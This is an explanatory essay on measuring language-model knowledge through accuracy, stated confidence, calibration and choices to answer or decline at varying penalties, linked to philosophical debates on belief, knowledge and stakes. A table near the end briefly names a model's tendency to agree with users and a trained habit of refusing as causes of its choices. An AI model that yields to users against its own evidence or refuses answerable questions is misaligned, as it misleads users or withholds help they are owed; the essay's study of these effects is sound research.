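# Measuring What a Language Model Knows by How It Acts at Different Stakes

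## Accuracy, stated confidence and action as measures of knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots run on these models, and people rely on them for facts about subjects such as medicine and law, so it matters what a given model knows. Researchers usually measure this by asking the model questions and counting the right answers. They also ask models how sure they are. A less common method lets the model choose whether to act on a claim or decline. If it acts, it gains something when the claim is true and loses something when the claim is false. Repeating the offer at different stakes, with more or less to gain and lose, shows which claims the model will act on and at what stakes.

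Suppose someone asks a model how many countries the Danube passes through, and it correctly answers ten, with a credence of 0.8 that its answer is right. (A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and here it means only the number that would explain the model's choices.) Accuracy records one right answer, as it would if the credence were 0.3 or 0.99. Stated confidence records the number the model writes when asked for one, which might be 80%, though many models would write 95%. Action records the model's choices. If a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a model that uses its credence will answer when a mistake loses 3 points and decline when a mistake loses 9. An observer who saw only those two choices could infer that the credence is between 0.75 and 0.9.

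### Accuracy without stakes

On most tests, a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions. Model A gives each of its answers a 0.8 probability of being correct. Model B is correctly certain of eight answers and has no idea about the other two. Both have an expected score of eight points, even though any of Model A's answers might be wrong and nobody needs to check the eight that Model B is certain of.

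In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The three different answers show that the model was guessing, yet a test that asked only once would have counted a lucky guess as knowledge.

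The scoring also encourages guesses. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models) and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune a model for such scores therefore select for guesses that look like settled answers.

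### How researchers obtain a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model, typically for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. The probability it gives is its stated confidence. Much of the method's appeal is that it works on any model that accepts text.

Token-probability confidence is the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and anyone with access to these numbers can see how much probability the answer received. On a multiple-choice question, this means comparing the probabilities of the letters. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that in this format, the probabilities of large models matched their rates of being right rather well. Free-text answers are harder to score because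 the same answer can be worded in different ways. The probability is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low figure may mean only that there were other ways to put the answer. Longer answers also tend to score lower, since multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller product. A common remedy for the effect of length is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36, or 0.6.

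The text before an answer also changes the measured confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and varied only the preceding text, across five open models and four question sets. The average token-probability confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and measure agreement as the share of samples that give the most common answer. If the model answers in eight of ten samples that the Danube passes through ten countries, agreement is 0.8. However, a model can give a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 computer science students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1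 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

The last method turns the model's answer into a new question. Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, then showed the answer back to it and asked whether it was true or false. The measure, which they call P(True), comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies. In the version that Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, use, option A means that the answer is correct and option B that it is not:

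P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.64 to A and 0.16 to B, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, P(True) is 0.64/0.80, or 0.8.

### Calibration and AUROC

Whatever the source of a confidence value, there are two separate things to want from it.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 80% confident in each of fifty answers and forty are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only thirty are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

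AUROC depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 on average. Suppose a model gives 90% and 80% confidence to its two right answers, and 85% and 60% to its two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 80% against 85%), so the AUROC is 0.75.

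A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 70% of the time and says "70%" every time, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found something similar when they compared methods on 842 questions that small Qwen2.5 models had answered. Stated confidence, after rescaling, had a lower calibration error than agreement across samples (0.037 against 0.070). But agreement did twice as well on their measure of how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, because the stated values were mostly close to the overall rate of right answers.

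A confidence score can have a good AUROC even if it doesn't depend on the model's answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a score based only on how hard each question was, and it had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. This is a problem for testing what a model knows, because how easy a question is differs from whether a particular answer to it is correct.

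AUROC also doesn't always rise with accuracy. Kapikiran and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, on 1,000 questions from medical entrance exams. GPT-4.1 got 42.2% right and Ministral-3-3B got 20.2%, but the AUROC of P(True) was 0.64 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Ministral-3-3B. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC, 0.71 to 0.57. They found no systematic effect of size across their five models when they used the best method for each. Kadavath and colleagues had found that self-evaluation improved with size within one family of models. The five newer models come from several developers, so differences in training may be hiding an effect of size.

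### Where stated confidence goes wrong

Small models state very high confidence almost regardless of the question. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a percentage confidence after each answer. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of answers. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683, and that separation came from the few answers rated below the ceiling. When the prompt asked for one of ten verbal confidence classes instead, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because the request disrupted their answering. The study used only one short prompt of each kind, and a fuller prompt might work better.

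The models still seem to contain the information. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found an AUROC of 0.554 for the model's stated confidence and 0.701 for a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the first token of its reply. The paper also reports 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but this figure should be set aside because the measure counts how many samples matched the answer key, which isn't available when the correct answer is unknown.

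Larger models do better, though they also mostly report a few round numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that in each of six models the three most frequent values made up at least 78% of all confidence reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Higher reports still tended to go with right answers, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 improved how well the reports separated right answers from wrong ones in every model tested, which is odd if the number is just a readout of a belief. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on academic multiple-choice questions and found AUROCs from 0.498, about chance, to 0.806.

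So the stated number is often crude, but it draws on an assessment the model made earlier. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced this assessment inside Gemma 3 27B. The model forms it while processing its answer, stores it at the position just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. When the researchers copied the internal state at that position from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The stored assessment also contained information that the token probabilities did not.

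It is less clear how much the wording of the request matters. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models the same questions in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. If all three measured the same underlying confidence, the results should have been correlated, and the researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and choices, and −0.069 between numbers and choices. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a score between 0 and 1 and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Both results can be true, because the Qwen models are far smaller and the change of format was far larger than a change of phrase. Neither shows whether a large model would report the same confidence in a different format.

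Kim and Kang found another weakness while holding the request constant. They had models rate answers, and the models stated on average only 0.056 more confidence in a correct answer than in a plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs, the models gave both answers the same number.

### The break-even threshold

Action needs a scoring rule that makes declining worthwhile when the model is unsure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use a simple one. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points (the penalty), and declining earns 0. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering is worth on average

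p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ

Declining is worth 0, so answering pays when p is greater than (1 − p)λ. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold. For the Danube answer, with p = 0.8, the sums come out like this:

| Penalty λ | Break-even threshold | Average value of answering at 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 | answer |
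| 1 | 0.50 | +0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 | answer |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | either |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 | decline |

The top row is the ordinary accuracy test. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and every model should answer every question, so the choice to answer doesn't show how confident each one is. The lower rows can separate these models by their credence. A model with a credence of 0.6 would already decline at λ = 3, while one with a credence of 0.95 would still answer at λ = 9.

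The formula also runs backwards. To set a threshold t, the tester makes the penalty t/(1 − t), which is how Kalai and colleagues propose to write it into test instructions. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75; the formula gives 3.)

A model's switching point is the highest threshold at which it still acts on a claim. Leaving out any penalty in the table that produces a tie, the Danube model's switching point is 0.75. Adding penalties between 3 and 9 would narrow the range in which its credence must lie. This assumes that the model chooses the option with the higher average score, and experiments are needed to tell whether real models do. Wang and colleagues found that models almost never declined, even at high penalties. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence does affect declining. In that study, a model at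 80% confidence was equally likely to answer or decline when its instructions set a threshold of about 67%.

Ghosh and colleagues set the penalty in their answer-or-pass format at 2, so the break-even threshold was two-thirds. In the number format, the Qwen models had stated a confidence of 90 or more on 13,121 of 15,000 questions. If those numbers were accurate, answering would earn at least 0.7 points per question on average, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those questions. They may have had doubts that their stated confidence did not reflect. It is equally possible that models this small did not follow the scoring rule and passed more or less at random.

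A similar gap appears in larger models. Twenty of the 33 models in Cacioli's *Atlas* had also taken a test in which they chose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Their scores on it had a rank correlation of 0.00 with how well their stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, though its stated confidence had a respectable AUROC of 0.769. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the mismatch.

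A disagreement between what a model states and what it does is therefore easy to produce, and it does not show which of the two is closer to what the model knows. The pattern of acting and declining across a range of stakes adds information only if the stakes at which the model switches between the two improve predictions of which of its claims are true, or of how it will behave later, over predictions made from accuracy and stated confidence alone.

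## Why acting on a claim can count as evidence of knowing it

### Ramsey's measure of belief

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey measured how strongly a person believes something by what the belief would lead them to do. He didn't trust feelings of conviction as a measure, since people often feel nothing in particular about the things they are surest of.

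One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one of the roads is probably right. Someone who could give directions is standing some way off across the fields. A traveller who is nearly certain won't walk far to ask. One with serious doubts will walk further, at least if the wrong road would cost much. Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of walking a distance d to ask. Asking is worth r − f(d). Going on without asking is worth pr + (1 − p)w on average, where p is the degree of belief that the road is right. At the greatest distance the traveller would walk, these two values are equal, and solving for p gives

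p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

Suppose taking the wrong road would mean a loss of 20 units, and a traveller will accept a loss of up to 4 units on a detour to ask the way. The traveller's degree of belief that the road is right is then 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. A model's switching point measures its degree of belief in the same way, with a penalty in place of the detour.

Ramsey thought that money bets were a sound way to measure belief in principle, but too crude. A pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy betting while others avoid it, and the offer of a bet may change the opinion it is supposed to measure. He proposed working out a person's values and degrees of belief together from a whole pattern of preferences. The same method can also separate what a model believes from how cautious it is.

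In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of credences and treated them instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility (the value of an option's possible outcomes, averaged by how probable they are). That reading suits language models because it requires a model's choices to be consistent enough for some number to fit them, but the number needn't correspond to a feeling or to any single quantity inside the model. If a model declines a question at a penalty of 3 and answers it at a penalty of 9, no credence fits both choices.

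### Acting on what one knows

People can be very sure of things that are false, so even a high degree of belief isn't enough for knowledge. Inferring knowledge from action requires a principle that connects the two. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath proposed one in 2002, which Hawthorne and Stanley call the Knowledge-Action Principle in *Knowledge and Action* (2008). Under this principle, someone who knows a claim p can rationally act as if p were true. More exactly, if it is rational for them to prefer something on the supposition that p is true, it is also rational for them to prefer it outright. So if it would be irrational for someone to act as if p were true, they don't know p.

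The best-known illustration is a pair of bank cases that Jason Stanley adapted in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) from earlier ones by Keith DeRose. Hannah and Sarah are driving home on a Friday afternoon and mean to deposit their pay, but the queue at the bank is long. Hannah knows the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago because she was there. In the low-stakes version, they have no bills coming up. Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow, and they drive on. In the high-stakes version, a bill is due soon and they have very little in their account. Sarah remarks that banks do change their hours, and Hannah concedes that she doesn't know it will be open. Stanley expects readers to agree with Hannah both times, though her evidence is the same in both cases.

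Suppose Hannah's credence that the bank will be open on Saturday is 0.95, and skipping the queue gains her 1 unit. If she waits and finds the bank closed, she loses 5 units in the first version and 500 in the second. The break-even thresholds are 5/6, or about 0.83, and 500/501, or about 0.998. Her credence is above the first threshold but below the second, so waiting until Saturday is sensible in the first version and reckless in the second. The principle implies that she doesn't know in the second version that the bank will be open, but doesn't rule out that she knows it in the first.

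Hawthorne and Stanley accept this principle but think it leaves out too much. Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket with an expected return of two dollars and is offered five dollars for it. The owner should sell, but selling *because* "this ticket will lose" is bad reasoning, even if the ticket does lose, since the owner doesn't know that it will. Their own principle is therefore that when the best option depends on whether p is true, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows p.

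Knowledge is hard to infer from behaviour because people who reason differently often make the same choice. A lottery ticket owner who thinks "I will lose" and one who compares the offer with the ticket's expected value may both sell. A different offer can distinguish them. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one prize of $5,000, an owner who took it for granted that the ticket would lose would sell for a cent, while an owner who considered the odds would want about 50 cents. Hawthorne and Stanley give the everyday example of a person who thinks rain is likely and takes an umbrella on a walk, while a person who believes it will rain stays at home. Repeating an offer at several stakes can therefore help distinguish the two ways of thinking.

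They also consider a driver at a fork who thinks it somewhat more likely that the restaurant is to the left. Turning left is rational, yet the driver doesn't know where the restaurant is. They reply that the driver is acting on the claim that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, rather than the claim that it is on the left, and the driver can know the weaker claim. A model that answers at a penalty of 1 may be in the same position. Answering would be reasonable even if it only had grounds for thinking its answer more likely right than wrong.

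### Treating a claim as settled

A test for taking a claim as given, stated wholly in terms of preferences, comes from Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*. An agent treats p as settled, over a set of choices, if supposing p would change none of its preferences among the options. Weatherson put this forward as an account of belief:

Bel(p) ↔ ∀A ∀B ∀q (A ≥_q B ↔ A ≥_(p∧q) B)

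Here A ≥_q B means that the agent thinks option A is at least as good as option B given q. In words, the agent believes p if and only if adding p to whatever else it supposes does not change its ranking of the options.

The test has to limit which options count, or people would count as believing very little. Weatherson imagines a bet that costs him a penny if he loses and wins him eternal paradise if a statue waves back at him. He would take the bet, but supposing that the statue won't wave, he would rather keep the penny. If every option counted, the test would imply that he doesn't believe the statue won't wave, which is absurd. He therefore includes only options that the agent can really choose and takes seriously.

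In Weatherson's main example, Harry and Louise are running for a train that may be a local, which stops where they want to go, or an express, which doesn't. Another passenger calls out that it is a local, so they can reasonably be about 0.9 confident that it is. If they board and it is a local, they get home a few minutes early. If it is an express, they get home a few minutes late, which hardly matters to Louise but would make Harry miss the start of his daughter's soccer game. The table gives illustrative values for their choices and adds a bet that wins $1 if the train is a local and loses $500 if it isn't, with odds taken from another of his examples.

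| Choice | Gain if local | Loss if express | Average value at 0.9 | Preference | Preference supposing it is a local | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louise boards | 1 | 2 | +0.7 | board | board | yes |
| Harry boards | 1 | 20 | −1.1 | wait | board | no |
| Either takes the bet | 1 | 500 | −49.1 | decline | accept | no |

When there are only two options, an agent passes this test if and only if it is willing to act. Supposing the claim true always favours acting, so the supposition leaves the agent's preference unchanged exactly when the agent already prefers to act. A switching point is therefore the highest break-even threshold at which an agent treats a claim as settled. The model with a credence of 0.8 in its answer about the Danube treats that answer as settled at a penalty of 3, but not at 9.

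At very low stakes, the test counts too many claims as settled. With no penalty, an agent prefers to answer however low its credence, so even a wild guess passes. Weatherson found a similar problem with claims that bear on no choice, such as whether Julius Caesar had breakfast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. He added the requirement that belief involve a credence above one-half. A penalty of 1 or more also rules out credences of one-half or lower.

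Someone may also be confident enough to act on each of two claims but not on both together. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a person who is 0.9 confident that one law is in force, 0.9 confident that a second is, and 0.8 confident that both are. If acting requires 0.85 confidence, this person acts on each claim but not on their conjunction. They count this against Fantl and McGrath's framework, because someone who knows two things should be able to combine them and know the result. A model with consistent credences can behave the same way, so a tester shouldn't score this pattern as an error.

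Another difficulty, which Ramsey had already seen, is that offering a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure. Weatherson remarks that Harry and Louise are not actually offered the bets that would measure their confidence, and that if they were, neither would believe that the train is a local. Likewise, a model told that it will lose 99 points for a mistake may treat as doubtful a claim that it would rely on without comment in an ordinary conversation. The test would then be accurate about the model under that penalty but misleading about its usual behavior.

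Weatherson has since changed his mind about part of this. In *Belief*, a chapter of his book *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) says he was mistaken to identify beliefs by the outputs of deliberation rather than its inputs. Two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, show the difference. Someone offers each of them a free choice between two bets. The first pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year's World Series, and the second pays $60 if the winner is the same team as in 2004. Both pick the second bet, but only Sully starts from the claim that the Red Sox won in 2004. He takes it as given and sees that the second bet can't do worse. Mack wonders whether it was 2005 and decides only that 2004 is very likely.

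The chapter's other character, Stubbie, uses a street directory for hiking as well as for driving, and he relies on ordinary facts whatever the stakes or the odds. Weatherson concludes that Stubbie does believe these things and is irrational to hold on to them so rigidly. A model that never declines, like those in Wang and colleagues' experiments, could be stubborn in the same way. It could also have a credence near 1 in every answer, or just ignore the penalty. Until a tester has seen a model decline some claims at stakes where it acts on others, its high switching points are weak evidence about its credences.

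### Whether high stakes remove knowledge

Harry and Louise have the same evidence. But if knowledge entitles people to act, and Harry shouldn't board, then Harry doesn't know that the train is a local, while Louise may well know it. Philosophers use the term pragmatic encroachment for the idea that what a person knows depends partly on their practical interests. *The Pragmatic Encroachment Debate* (Roeber 2016) calls supporters of this idea pragmatists and its opponents purists. Weatherson's 2005 paper takes a position somewhere between the two. On that account, both passengers should be about 90% confident whatever the stakes, and the stakes affect only whether that much confidence amounts to belief, as it does for Louise but not for Harry.

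The purists' case draws heavily on *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (Brown, 2008), which argues that people can know something and still be wrong to act on it. For example, Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept a bet that pays her £1 if she was and in which she loses her home if she wasn't. In another example, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, she stops to read the notes. A student asks whether she doesn't even know which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but she shouldn't operate before checking. If the nurse is right, the high stakes don't change whether the surgeon knows which kidney to remove, but they raise the standard she must meet before operating.

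A pragmatist can reply that people in these cases don't know, because the stakes are too high, even if the nurse says they do. Brown answers that Stanley and others can't defend the link between knowledge and action this way, because they use that link to argue that stakes affect knowledge. Brown adds that the reply doesn't cover bets at long odds when the stakes are low. Liz would also be irrational to risk £3 for a minute fraction of a penny, yet nobody would call £3 high stakes.

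Hawthorne and Stanley also reply that Liz does know and that taking the bet would be appropriate. It only seems wrong because a person who takes such bets has a trait that will lead to disaster in similar situations where she merely thinks she knows. Brown finds this reply unstable. If those situations could easily arise, Liz's belief is too unsafe to count as knowledge, and if they are remote, the trait does little harm. This seems a good answer. The surgeon is a weaker example, since checking the notes takes almost no effort and even a tiny doubt justifies it. Her behaviour fits a credence of 0.999, so it doesn't settle whether such a credence amounts to knowledge.

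Part of the case for encroachment rests on what people would naturally say about the bank case. Rose, Machery and colleagues tested this in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019) by presenting high- and low-stakes versions of a bank case to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries, in 14 languages. The stakes made no difference at any site to whether people said that the character knew. The participants had noticed the difference in stakes, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The researchers conclude that the finding undercuts a core motivation for pragmatism and for contextualism, the view that the standard for "knowing" varies with the conversation in which someone uses the word.

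*Nothing at Stake* used an evidence-fixed prompt, which describes the evidence a character has and asks whether the character knows. A later study, *A Puzzle about Knowledge Ascriptions*, also used an evidence-seeking prompt, which asks how much evidence the character would need to collect to know. Across 17 populations in 11 countries, stakes again had no effect on answers to the evidence-fixed prompt, but they did affect answers to the evidence-seeking prompt. So stakes seem to matter to people when they think about how much checking knowledge takes, but not when they judge whether someone with given evidence knows. Human judgements about knowledge, like a model's confidence, depend on how researchers ask for them.

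Surveys can't settle the argument from principle. If knowing something makes it all right to act on it, and the same evidence makes acting all right for Louise but not for Harry, then encroachment follows whatever most people say about the bank cases. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* (2018) examines one way to avoid this conclusion, which is to agree that what a person knows is always a reason to act but add that other considerations can defeat that reason. Hannah could know that the bank will be open, and so have a reason to wait, but the risk of a missed payment would defeat that reason. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) let practical factors move a threshold for belief without accepting encroachment. Roeber thinks that the pragmatists' arguments from principles and from cases both face insurmountable problems. The dispute is still open, and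 a test of a model shouldn't depend on its outcome.

### One model at two stakes

A model might answer a question at a penalty of 3 and decline the same question at a penalty of 99. The break-even thresholds at these penalties are 0.75 and 0.99, respectively.

A pragmatist can say that the model knows the answer under the first penalty but not under the second, even though only one number in the prompt has changed. Pragmatists already accept that Hannah's knowledge can depend on the stakes in this way. A purist will say that if the model knew the answer, it knew it both times, and that acting under the larger penalty required more than knowledge. On Weatherson's 2005 view, the same credence counts as belief under the small penalty but not under the large one.

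Hawthorne and Stanley's view is more open to challenge, because it treats whatever someone knows as having probability 1. An agent that knows its answer should then act on it at any penalty, so its switching point should have no upper limit. Declining suggests that the model doesn't know the answer but doesn't prove it, since Hawthorne and Stanley allow that people sometimes fail to act on what they know. Their example is someone who knows they turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious about it after leaving the house. On their view, this person shouldn't go back to check, though doing so would be excusable. Similarly, a model trained to be cautious might decline even when it knows the answer.

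All of them can agree that if the model chooses by average score, its credence in the answer lies between 0.75 and 0.99. A tester can report that range without taking a side in the philosophical dispute. If the tester reports instead that the model "knows" or "doesn't know" the answer, the report has to specify the stakes.

### Belief and knowledge in language models

The argument so far assumes that a model can have a credence. In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, and that models may plausibly have them, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them (stated confidence, agreement across samples and token probabilities) may not track them. Methods agreed poorly in Ghosh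 and colleagues' experiments, which makes this warning hard to dismiss. The same doubt applies to measuring credences by a model's choices at different stakes.

Dispositional accounts of belief leave less room for scepticism. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a suitable pattern of dispositions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) summarises his view as one on which stable patterns in a system's outward behaviour matter, rather than its underlying architecture. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, similarly hold that a main mark of believing a claim is a disposition to reason and act in ways that make sense if the claim is true, though they think little would be lost by speaking of "belief-like states" instead. If these accounts are right, a readiness to make certain choices at different stakes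 is part of believing a claim, and not only a symptom of it. Other dispositions count too, so a model that bets heavily on a claim and contradicts it in its next answer has a mixed pattern, and a dispositionalist may well say that the question of whether it believes the claim has no plain yes or no answer.

Freedman and Toni tested whether models' choices have a stable pattern. They had four families of models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high, and name the attribute that mattered most. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute from 400 problems in each area, then used the weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, so the choices were systematic. But the attribute a model named was the most important one according to the weights only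 61.0% of the time. Part of the mismatch may come from the weights, which are a simple reconstruction and not a record of what happened inside the model. The experiment also measured priorities among attributes, not reliance on claims that are true or false.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2025) set a stricter standard, with four conditions that an internal state of a model should meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate, at least where the model has had good information. It should be coherent, so that a high credence in a claim goes with a low credence in its denial. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works across subjects such as geography and medicine. And the model should use it in producing its outputs. Stated confidence can meet the first three conditions without influencing what the model does. Offering choices at different stakes most directly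 tests the fourth, though it takes statistical tests to show that the choices follow the credence. Testing the other three requires a broad set of claims with known answers, some of them logically related.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge, as opposed to belief, into conditions on a language model. One requires the model to be confident of a true claim and of everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that contradicts it. A small model, Llama-3-8B, failed this for the claim that platypuses are mammals, because it affirmed the claim but also affirmed that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. A looser definition considers only relevant related claims and requires them to hold up only for the most part. By that definition, the model did know that platypuses are mammals. A third definition requires a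 justification, and a fourth requires a belief that comes from aiming at the truth. The fifth treats knowledge as basic, so a model knows whatever its store of knowledge contains.

Llama-3-8B might have bet on "platypuses are mammals" even with a high penalty for being wrong, and a test of that claim alone would then have missed the contradiction. Adding bets on whether any mammals lay eggs might expose it.

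Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. The definition that requires aiming at the truth had the most support overall, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing with it. When asked whether the language models of the time knew things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Those models were far weaker than the models of 2026, so the answers might be different today. But much of the disagreement was about what knowledge is, which better models won't resolve.

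### Truth, grounds and luck

If a model acts on a claim across a range of stakes, and stops at a level consistent with its other choices, it is disposed to rely on that claim up to that level. Behaviour alone cannot establish more than this disposition, and every definition of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues' respondents favoured requires more.

Truth is the easiest requirement to add, because the tester can compare the claim with the facts. This check has to be separate from the test, since a model that has learned a common misconception will bet on it as heavily as on a fact.

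Good grounds are harder to check. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing a belief to training data that states the claim, or having the model explain its answer and verifying each step. Llama-3-8B's explanation of why platypuses are mammals passed this step-by-step check. But an explanation given on request may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Freedman and Toni's experiment suggests this, since it found a gap between choices and stated reasons. Fierro and colleagues also raise the possibility of looking at the model's internal processes to tell whether it recalled a fact or guessed.

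A belief can also be true by luck. In one of Brown's examples, a woman checks the train timetable online before leaving to meet her partner for lunch and sees an express at 12.20. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, but by coincidence the current one also has a 12.20 express. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but many philosophers deny that she knows, because she is right only by accident. People outside philosophy tend to agree. A *Registered Replication Report* with 4,724 participants in 19 regions found that participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case of justified true belief than in a lucky one, although an earlier experiment on one such case had found no difference.

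Brown uses the example to show that acting on a claim can be appropriate without knowledge, since the woman is right to rely on the timetable. The example also shows why no set of stakes could detect this kind of luck. She would accept the same bets on the 12.20 train as a passenger who had read the genuine timetable. Likewise, a model might have learned a museum's closing time from an old web page, and the museum might have since changed its hours and changed them back. The model's switching point could be the same as that of a model trained on the current page. To tell the two models apart, a tester would have to trace where each got the claim, or ask about a museum that changed its hours and didn't change them back.

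## Choosing the decision to put to the model

A tester can let a model choose whether to answer a question, bet on its answer, look the answer up, hand the question to someone else, or keep its answer when a user disputes it. Declining has a different downside in each case, and factors other than the model's credence can affect each choice.

| Choice | Acting on the claim | Declining | Cost of declining | Another possible cause of the choice |
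|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or decline | giving the answer | saying "I don't know" | the points a right answer would earn | a trained habit of answering, or of refusing |
| Bet | staking points on the claim | staking little or nothing, or backing the other side | the winnings given up | dislike of losses; deference to the quoted odds |
| Look it up | answering from memory | running a search | a fee or a delay, or nothing if searching is free | a habit of using any available tool |
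| Hand it over | answering without help | passing the question to a person or another model | the helper's fee, or the helper's mistakes | a wrong estimate of the helper's ability; reluctance to defer |
| Keep or change | repeating the answer | giving a different one | the points lost if the first answer was right | a tendency to agree with users |

### Precedents in animals and people

Psychologists can't ask a monkey how sure it is, so they developed tests that let the animal opt out. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an Arctic fox, describes two designs used with rhesus macaques. Hampton showed a monkey a picture that it had to recognise after a delay, but on some trials it could skip the test for a less preferred food. The monkeys tended to skip after long delays, when their memory was worse. Kornell, Son and Terrace had a monkey pick out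 a picture it had seen before and then touch one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the monkey had been right and nothing if it had been wrong, while the low-confidence icon always brought a small reward. For a monkey that simply maximises its food, the break-even threshold for choosing the high-confidence icon is the small reward divided by the large one.

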